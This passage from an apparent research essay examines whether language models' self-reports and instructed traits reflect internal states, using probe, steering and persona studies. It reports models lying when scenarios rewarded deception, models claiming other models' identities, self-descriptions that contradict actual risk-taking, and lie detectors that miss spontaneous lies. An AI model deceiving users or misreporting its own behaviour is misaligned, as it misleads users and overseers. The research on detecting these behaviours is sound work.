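| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 | −2.41 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 | −1.12 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 | −0.48, too few uses to interpret |

The 1.17-point fall somewhat overstates the effect of the wording, because ratings also fell a little after the status tool. Szeider estimates that the relief tool lowered ratings by 0.87 points more than the status tool did. For GPT-5.1 alone, the difference between the tools wasn't statistically significant. Its ratings had little room to change, since they averaged only about 2 when it used the relief tool.

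The models chose when to use the tools, so timing could also explain a lower rating after the relief tool. A model might call that tool when its rating is unusually high, and the next rating would then probably be lower whatever the tool's name. The comparison with the status tool helps rule this out only if models use both tools at similar levels of strain. Researchers could settle this by triggering the tools at random moments.

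According to the abstract, an instruction to ignore the wording does not suppress the effect. The full results support this for only two of the four models, Gemini and Grok. Claude Opus 4.5 avoided the tool in all ten runs, so there was no change to measure, and GPT-5.1 used it only 16 times. Gemini's drop of 2.41 is also less certain than it looks. It is an average that gives every run equal weight, although one run with almost no effect contributed 17 of the 45 uses. The average across uses was 1.71.

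Szeider argues that the results for Gemini and Grok count against simple obedience, because a model only following the tool's wording should have stopped when the system prompt told it to. This is a reasonable argument against the simplest version of the compliance confound, but it doesn't rule out demand characteristics, since a model might still give the rating that seems to fit someone who has just pressed a reset button. It might also lower its rating to stay consistent with its decision to use the tool. Szeider acknowledges both explanations.

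To find out which words mattered, Szeider paired a relief-themed description with a neutral completion message, and a neutral description with a relief-themed message. The relief-themed description alone lowered ratings by 1.29 points on average, about as much as the full version. For Gemini, the relief-themed message alone was equally effective. But the "neutral" description still offered a "fresh start", so neither version completely removed the suggestion of relief.

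The models may have lowered their ratings because a lower number suited the story. Or the description may have changed something in their processing, much as a sugar pill can reduce the pain a patient feels, and the models may have reported that change correctly. The outputs alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. In either case, a lower rating of strain doesn't show whether the task is going better.

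### Models that accept another model's name

A model's answer to "Who are you?" can be just as easy to change. *Unprompted, Kimi K3 claimed to be Claude in 40% of direct queries*, a July 2026 post, reports an experiment in which researchers gave seven models an identity by adding one line to their system prompts. In 29 of 38 pairings of a model with another model's identity, the model accepted the new identity at least 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, said it was Kimi in all ten attempts. Models also changed their stated training cutoff dates to fit the new name.

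Kimi K3 was an exception. It claimed to be Claude in 4 of 10 replies with no system prompt, but agreed in only 5 of 10 when told "You are Claude". Three days later the unprompted claims had disappeared, and the researchers suspect that the developer had changed something on its servers. Some refusals may also have come from training, because developers have reason to stop their models from calling themselves ChatGPT.

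If a model says it is Claude and then behaves more like Claude, it might seem to be drawing on knowledge of Claude. GLM 5.2 looked like a good example. The researchers gave it scenarios that rewarded lying, such as one in which a hiring manager would only consider candidates who claimed to have finished summarising a document. GLM lied in 63% to 69% of replies with no system prompt, and in 22% when told it was Claude.

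Further controls left little reason to credit the name for the drop in lying. GLM lied in 20% to 40% of replies when the prompt called it ChatGPT, GLM or simply a helpful assistant. A system prompt containing only the date lowered the rate to 43%. Much of the improvement therefore came from having any system prompt, and most of the rest from being addressed as an assistant. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B lied more often when told that they were Claude, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself hardly ever lied in these scenarios.

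GLM's style did change towards what it seems to have learned about Claude. It began 42% of its replies with phrases such as "I want to be direct with you", up from 12%, while the real Claude did so in 88%. But GLM also used "I appreciate" in 61% of replies, compared with 1% for Claude. The comparison is exploratory because the researchers picked these phrases by hand. It looks like another case of a model caricaturing a persona, and it shows why some resemblance to a named target isn't enough to establish that a model knows the target accurately.

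### Controls and what they exclude

Each control in the table addresses a different way in which obedience could look like self-knowledge. The examples use the two hedging models.

| Control | Example | Explanation it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Default baseline | Count hedges under a neutral prompt, and again with an irrelevant line such as the date. | The model behaves this way only because of the instruction, or because it has any system prompt at all. |
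| Traits the model lacks | Tell a model that never writes in rhyme to do so, and compare how well it performs this and hedging. | The model can perform almost any trait it has a word for, so performing the one it claims means little. |
| Other models with the same instruction | Tell both models to hedge heavily. | The result reflects what the word means to language models in general. |
| Relative instructions | Tell both models to hedge twice as much as they normally do. | Each model is aiming for a fixed level that the instruction suggests. |
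| Counter-instructions | Describe the model as a heavy hedger, then tell it to ignore that description when it rates itself. | The self-rating simply follows the description in the prompt. |
| Judges who don't know the condition | Hide the prompts from whoever scores the replies. | The judge finds the trait because it expects to. |

A counter-instruction rules out an explanation only if the effect persists despite it. Suppose a model rates itself as a heavy hedger, but the rating falls when a researcher tells it to ignore any suggestion that it hedges. Either rating may be a result of obedience. A model can also respond to an instruction by avoiding the situation that the researcher wanted to measure, as Claude Opus 4.5 did with Szeider's instruction.

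Traits that a model lacks are useful only if researchers have measured their absence. They can't rely on the model's statement that it never flatters people, because the test is supposed to check that kind of claim. They can choose a trait that almost never appears in the model's default replies, or use a copy of the model from before they trained the trait into it.

Orne's experience shows why judges shouldn't know which condition a subject is in. While watching students he knew were simulating hypnosis, he noticed about a dozen blatant mistakes and wondered how his colleagues could miss them. When he became the hypnotist again and didn't know who was simulating, he couldn't tell the simulators from the hypnotized students, even with what he had learned. A model that scores replies for arrogance could be similarly biased if its prompt reveals which replies came from a model told to be arrogant.

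Hiding the prompt from the judge may not be enough, because a reply can reveal it. A model told to hedge heavily might start by saying it will be very cautious. Orne found it useful to have the hypnotist guess, at the end of each session, whether the person had been simulating. Researchers can likewise ask the judge to guess which instruction produced each reply. If the judge guesses well even when the trait scores are similar, something in the replies other than the trait reveals the instruction. The researchers who gave GLM new identities had judges score its replies again with the identities hidden, and the largest gap in lying between conditions stayed at about 47 percentage points. The judges' knowledge of the assigned name therefore doesn't explain that gap, although the name itself turned out to matter much less than it first seemed to.

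## Is instructed behaviour the same thing inside the model as uninstructed behaviour?

The earlier worked example placed a model's default hedging, 4 hedges per 100 words, on a range set by two instructions. This assumes that default and instructed hedging differ only in amount. But the model might hedge by default when its activations carry signs of doubt about an answer, whereas under "hedge heavily" it might add "perhaps" to every other sentence, even in simple arithmetic. In that case, we couldn't distinguish the two by counting words, and we would learn little about default hedging, such as which subjects bring it on, by studying the instructed kind.

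Comparing a self-rating with a default count avoids this problem, because neither involves an instruction to hedge. Any inference from instructed to default behaviour depends on how much the two have in common inside the network. Researchers have studied this for deception, risk-taking and expressed mood, and the overlap they found varies a great deal.

### What goes into a trait direction

Many of the directions researchers use for probes and steering come from instructed behaviour. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, built a happiness probe in a typical way. They had a model answer 20 to 24 neutral questions with an instruction to be happy in its system prompt, and again with an instruction to be sad. The probe's direction is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of replies.

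If we pretend that the ingredients of an activation simply add up, the subtraction looks like this:

"be happy" activation = question + acting + happiness + wording A

"be sad" activation = question + acting + sadness + wording B

difference = (happiness − sadness) + (wording A − wording B).

The subtraction removes the effects of the questions and of following any instruction to act. It leaves anything that differs between the two instructions, including traces of their wording. The result also reflects performed happiness, which may be stronger or simpler than anything in the model's ordinary replies.

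Using several wordings reduces the first problem. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (Razdan and Balamurugan, 2026) uses traits such as sycophancy and optimism, each defined by five pairs of opposed instructions and twenty questions. Averaging over five wordings reduces the effect of any one wording's quirks, but it can't remove what all five share, such as a demand to display the trait openly.

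### Lying on command and lying unprompted

Deception makes a good test case because researchers can either tell a model to lie or give it a reason to lie. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, did both with Llama-3.1-70B. Every system prompt described a situation and stated a fact, and the user asked about that fact. In the instructed version, the prompt also told the model to be honest, to make something up (fabrication) or to leave something out (omission). In the spontaneous version, the prompt gave no such instruction, but the situation gave the model an incentive to deceive, and a judge model decided whether it had deceived.

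Luikham built one deception direction from each version and measured the angle between them using the cosine:

cosine = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where a and b are the two directions. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Measured over the words of the reply, it was 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with about 0.011 for chance. Squaring the cosine gives the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other, which is about 27% for fabrication and 19% for omission. The overlap is far too large to be a coincidence, but most of each direction is specific to its own version.

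The shared part could represent a contradiction rather than an intention to deceive. In both versions, a fabricated reply contradicts a fact stated in the system prompt, and that contradiction could show up in the activations whatever led the model to write the reply.

Luikham also trained classifiers to separate honest from deceptive replies in one version and tested them on the other. Each score below is the average of the accuracy on honest replies and the accuracy on deceptive replies, so guessing would score 0.50.

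| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.00 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.98 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.93 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.89 |

A classifier trained on spontaneous lies recognised almost all instructed ones, while one trained on instructed lies did slightly less well on spontaneous ones. The difference was much larger when the classifier also had to identify the kind of deception. After training on instructed examples, it recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, whereas after training on spontaneous examples it recognised at least 92% of each kind when instructed.

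For steering, the instructed direction instead had the larger effect on fabrication, which a judge scored from 0 to 100. Adding it raised the average score on spontaneous prompts from 6.2 to 84.8, while adding the spontaneous direction to prompts that demanded honesty raised the score only from 0 to 22.4. Omission showed no such gap, and the spontaneous direction raised the score on prompts that demanded honesty from 1.1 to 80.9.

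Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a classifier trained on it has to learn something more general, while instructed deception is "loud" and has a stronger effect when used for steering. The labels could also matter, because the instruction determined which instructed replies counted as deceptive, so a classifier could score well by detecting the instruction.

Successful steering across versions is weaker evidence of a common process than it seems, because two directions can have similar effects on a reply without having much in common. The directions that steered best came from the last token of the prompt, just before the reply. At that token, the cosine between the instructed and spontaneous directions was only 0.052 for fabrication and 0.008 for omission. Luikham measured those cosines at a later layer than the ones used for steering, so the steering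 directions may have been more alike than this.

These results come from one model and from scenarios that another model wrote. The overlap may also be smaller for lies that are harder to spot. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector separated instructed lies from the truth almost perfectly but caught fewer than one in ten spontaneous lies.

### Taking out the instruction's share

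When steering changes a behaviour, the whole direction gets the credit, although only part of it may have done the work. Razdan and Balamurugan demonstrated the problem with a more elaborate kind of steering. It uses a conceptor, a filter fitted to the way activations vary while a model shows a trait:

new activation = m + β(I − C)(h − m).

Here h is the original activation, m is the average activation when the model shows the trait, C is the filter, I is the identity, which leaves activations unchanged, and β is a multiplier. Subtracting C is supposed to shrink the variation that goes with the trait. With β set to 2, however, the multiplier increased the variation more than the filter reduced it. For example, if the filter shrinks a deviation to 0.9 of its size, doubling it gives 1.8 times the original.

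To find out what the filter contributed, the researchers set C to zero and kept m and β the same. In all twelve combinations of model and trait, the difference in how strongly replies showed the trait was compatible with zero, although some intervals were wide enough to allow a modest effect. The filter did change the wording in 285 of 480 pairs of replies. If the researchers had compared against an unsteered model instead, they could have attributed effects of m and β to the filter.

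The same reasoning applies to a direction built from instructions. Before attributing anything to the trait, researchers have to remove the part of the direction that comes from the wording and see what is left. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) did this for risk-taking in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

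They built directions from four kinds of material. The first was task instructions that told the model what to do in a particular game, such as "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible". The second was the model's own choices without such instructions. The researchers sorted game boards by how many cards the model was inclined to turn over, then subtracted its activations on boards where it was cautious from those on boards where it was bold. The other two were descriptions of risk-taking people and Big Five profiles that never mentioned risk.

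The researchers added each direction while the model played the Columbia Card Task or a game of pumping up a balloon that may burst, and while it answered two questionnaires. The table gives the median effects as multiples of the typical effect of a random direction. The researchers counted only effects above 3.5.

| Source of the direction | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
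| Task instructions | 6.2 | 33.4 on a risk questionnaire, 6.9 on the Big Five |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Only task instructions reliably changed both what the models did and how they described themselves. This could mean that an instruction to take risks taps a general disposition, or that it contains shortcuts to each result. The researchers therefore defined twelve directions for superficial cues such as task wording, large quantities and answer format, and removed them:

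v′ = v − Σ (v · qᵢ) qᵢ,

where v is the steering direction and the qᵢ are unit directions, all at right angles to one another, that together cover the cues. After this, the task-instruction directions kept 32% of their effect on behaviour (95% interval 18% to 47%), too little to stand out from random directions at any strength the researchers tried. The own-choice directions kept 74%. The effects on self-report were more robust, with all three kinds of direction that had such effects keeping about 65%.

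Most of the loss came from cues about quantity, which makes sense because the instruction was to flip "as many cards as possible". The test may be slightly too strict, because taking a risk in this game means turning over more cards. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that the cues may express part of the intended behaviour. But the own-choice directions also came from card counts, and they lost much less.

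The own-choice directions are harder to interpret. The boards on which a model turned over many cards were probably the more attractive ones, so a direction built from them could represent "this is a good bet" rather than a taste for risk. Directions built from one game also kept only 7% of their effect in the other, so they reflect uninstructed behaviour in a single task rather than a general disposition.

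The researchers compared instructed and uninstructed behaviour most directly by removing from each kind of direction its overlap with the other. Both kinds kept about 92% of their effect on behaviour, so being told to take risks and choosing to take them changed behaviour through largely separate directions, unlike the two forms of deception. The effects may still converge later in the network. When the researchers removed the other kind's directions from the activations at every layer, the effect of task instructions fell to 61% and that of the model's own choices to 40%. Some of this drop could reflect damage to processes the model needs for any answer.

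Self-report and behaviour were so weakly linked that the researchers could make them diverge. They combined a direction that increased risk-taking with one that changed self-description, then reversed the second. In 77% of these reversed combinations, reported and actual risk-taking changed in opposite ways, so a model could describe itself as more cautious while taking bigger risks.

### Performed moods and reported moods

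Martorell and Bianchi used their probes to check whether models' ratings of their own states match anything inside the models. They studied happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity in each of eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After every turn, the researchers asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, to rate one of these states from 0 to 9. They use the names of the states only as labels for directions and take no position on whether models have experiences.

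To validate the probes, they had models rewrite replies under instructions such as "Please respond in the happiest way possible." They then deleted the instruction from the conversation and measured the probe on the new reply. In all 32 combinations, replies written to express the named state scored higher than those written to express its opposite, and the difference was statistically significant in 31.

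Deleting the instruction is useful because it ensures that the probe was responding to the reply and not to the word "happiest" in the prompt. But the probes were also built from instructed replies, so this check shows that a probe built from some instructed replies works on others, not that it detects whatever varies in the model's ordinary replies.

The models' ratings were barely related to the probe scores measured on the reply before the question. In the 13 combinations with a significant positive association, the probe scores explained an average of 2% of the variation in the ratings. Over the ten turns, ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose while the corresponding probe scores fell.

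The association was much stronger after the question. At the start of the model's answer, the probe explained an average of 13.6% of the variation in the 19 combinations with a significant positive association. The question also changed the measurement. The probe's reading at the start of the answer differed from its reading at the start of the model's next ordinary reply by a median of 3.1 standard deviations.

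A question about the length of the previous reply moved the probes by the same median amount. The shift therefore doesn't show that being asked about happiness makes a model happier or sadder. Asking for a single number may put the network into a very different state from ordinary conversation. That state still held some information relevant to the rating, because steering along a probe changed the rating as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations. But the rating was most closely related to the probe for its own concept in only 9 of them. A model's rating of its own state was also almost as closely related to its rating of the user's state as to its rating of "the assistant".

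The ratings may have failed to match the earlier probe scores because they are poor descriptions, or because the probes measure performed mood, which needn't be what an uninstructed rating is about. Martorell and Bianchi accept that their probes may capture something closer to expressed emotion, but reply that a rating that doesn't even match the emotion expressed in the preceding reply is a poor measure of that emotion. This is a fair criticism of the ratings, but it leaves open whether performed and unprompted moods are alike inside the model.

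The size of the shift matters for any test that pairs a self-description with a probe. Orne's demand characteristics concern what participants infer from a question, but here even an irrelevant question changed the measurement. Researchers who want to measure a model's default state have to do so before they ask it any questions.

### "Think about aquariums"

An instruction can also change activations without visibly changing the text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated concept, such as aquariums. For comparison, Lindsey also told them to copy it out while not thinking about the concept. The models wrote the same sentence in both conditions. Lindsey then measured how closely the activations on each word matched a direction for that concept.

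In every model, the concept was stronger on average in the "think" condition than in the "don't think" condition. In most models, the concept was also stronger than unrelated words under "don't think", so it was still somewhat present when the model was told to avoid it. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as a direct order.

Just mentioning a concept leaves some trace of it in the activations, so Lindsey also tried prompts that used similar words but contained no instruction. There was little or no difference between the results for "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". The models were therefore responding to the instruction, not just to a negative word.

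In older models, the concept was still present in the final layer, which determines the next word, as if the model were about to say it. In Claude Opus 4.1, it faded to the baseline before that layer. Lindsey suspects that the models use much the same mechanism as when they are told to talk about a concept, and notes that this control may not require the models to be aware of their own states.

This matters for tests that suppress a behaviour. If a model told not to hedge stops writing "perhaps", the process that normally leads to hedging may still be running with its output blocked. The aquarium results make this plausible but don't demonstrate it, because a concept just introduced by a prompt is much simpler than a habit acquired in training. A probe for hedging, built from default replies, could check whether the habit itself had weakened.

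### Is the default assistant also a performance?

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a view on which a model plays a character even when it behaves "like itself". In pretraining, a network learns to imitate a huge range of characters, because predicting a novel or a forum argument requires some model of the people in it. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. On this view, an instruction such as "be more cautious" changes how the model plays a character it is already playing. This undermines the comparison so far, which has treated default behaviour as real and instructed behaviour as acting.

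Marks and colleagues cite work in which features inside the model that respond to sarcasm or sycophancy in human writing produce the same behaviour in the Assistant when researchers activate them. They also cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, in which the same trait directions accounted for changes caused by prompts and changes caused by training. If that holds generally, instructed and trained sarcasm differ mainly in whether a prompt or training strengthens the sarcasm direction.

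Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, studied how an assigned role relates to the default one using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, few of which are active at once. The main model, Gemma 3 4B, replied to emotional messages as itself or as one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), or wrote stories. After heavy filtering, the Assistant and the assigned characters shared 30, 44 and 24 features at early, middle and late layers, while the Assistant and the stories shared only 1, 7 and 4.

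An assigned character therefore seems to add to the Assistant more than replace it, which supports the idea that the difference is one of degree. Part of the overlap may be due to similar wording, because many of the prompts for the Assistant and for the characters were identical apart from a line such as "You are" followed by the character, while the story prompts asked for a different kind of text. The researchers discarded features that disappeared when they reworded these framings, which reduces the problem.

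A persona prompt can also change much more than the intended trait. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) compared the shifts that persona prompts caused inside Llama 3.1 8B with a set of directions for empathy, and about 97% of the shifts' squared size lay outside those directions. So even if every trait is a performance, adding a persona isn't the same as strengthening one trait of the default character.

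Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their view explains. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued an unfinished user message about a coin toss that would decide which of two tasks the model had to do. The message stopped just before the result. When heads led to a task the model prefers and tails to a harmful one, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of the experiment, the model before post-training gave the two outcomes roughly equal chances. Post-training therefore seems to have done more than choose a character for the Assistant's lines, although that character's preferences may simply leak into other text.

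The best reply to the persona view is that the Assistant is a character, but models adopt some characters more deeply than others. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) cite the philosopher David Chalmers's distinction between playing a role and realising it. They gave models the identities of historical figures and used probes to measure whether the network represented statements as true or false. For instance, a model playing Darwin might say that light travels through an invisible "aether", as people of his time believed.

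A system prompt alone made Llama 3.3 70B identify as the character every time, but it changed the model's internal representation of truth very little. The effects of training varied widely in size. In the table, a shift of 0 means no change, and 1 would move a falsehood all the way to where the network normally represents true statements.

| Training given to Llama 3.3 70B | Shift towards "true" | Defended the claim when challenged | Relied on the claim in later reasoning |
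|---|---|---|---|
| 300 example answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Maiya and colleagues' character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful data that made the model broadly malicious | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row covers different falsehoods from the other rows, such as denials of historical atrocities, so only the broad pattern is comparable. That pattern suggests that a model can play a prompted character convincingly while its internal representation of the world stays the same. *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a similar contrast in behaviour. A Qwen model told to "act paranoid" repeatedly broke off to say that it was an AI and to recommend professional help, whereas models fine-tuned on paranoid responses gave paranoid interpretations without such disclaimers.

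If the default Assistant resembles the deeply trained characters, an instruction to exaggerate one of its traits may produce only a shallow imitation of that trait. These experiments don't show whether it does resemble them, and probes for the truth of factual claims may not be a good guide to habits such as hedging. Training doesn't guarantee depth either, since training on 300 examples had little effect inside the network. Prompting also had some effect on the probes, which consistently scored falsehoods that the prompted character would have believed as less false than ones the character would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues describe their results as a spectrum, which fits the claim that enacted and default behaviour differ in degree. But the differences are large enough that a researcher can't assume a prompted trait is a good substitute for a trained one.
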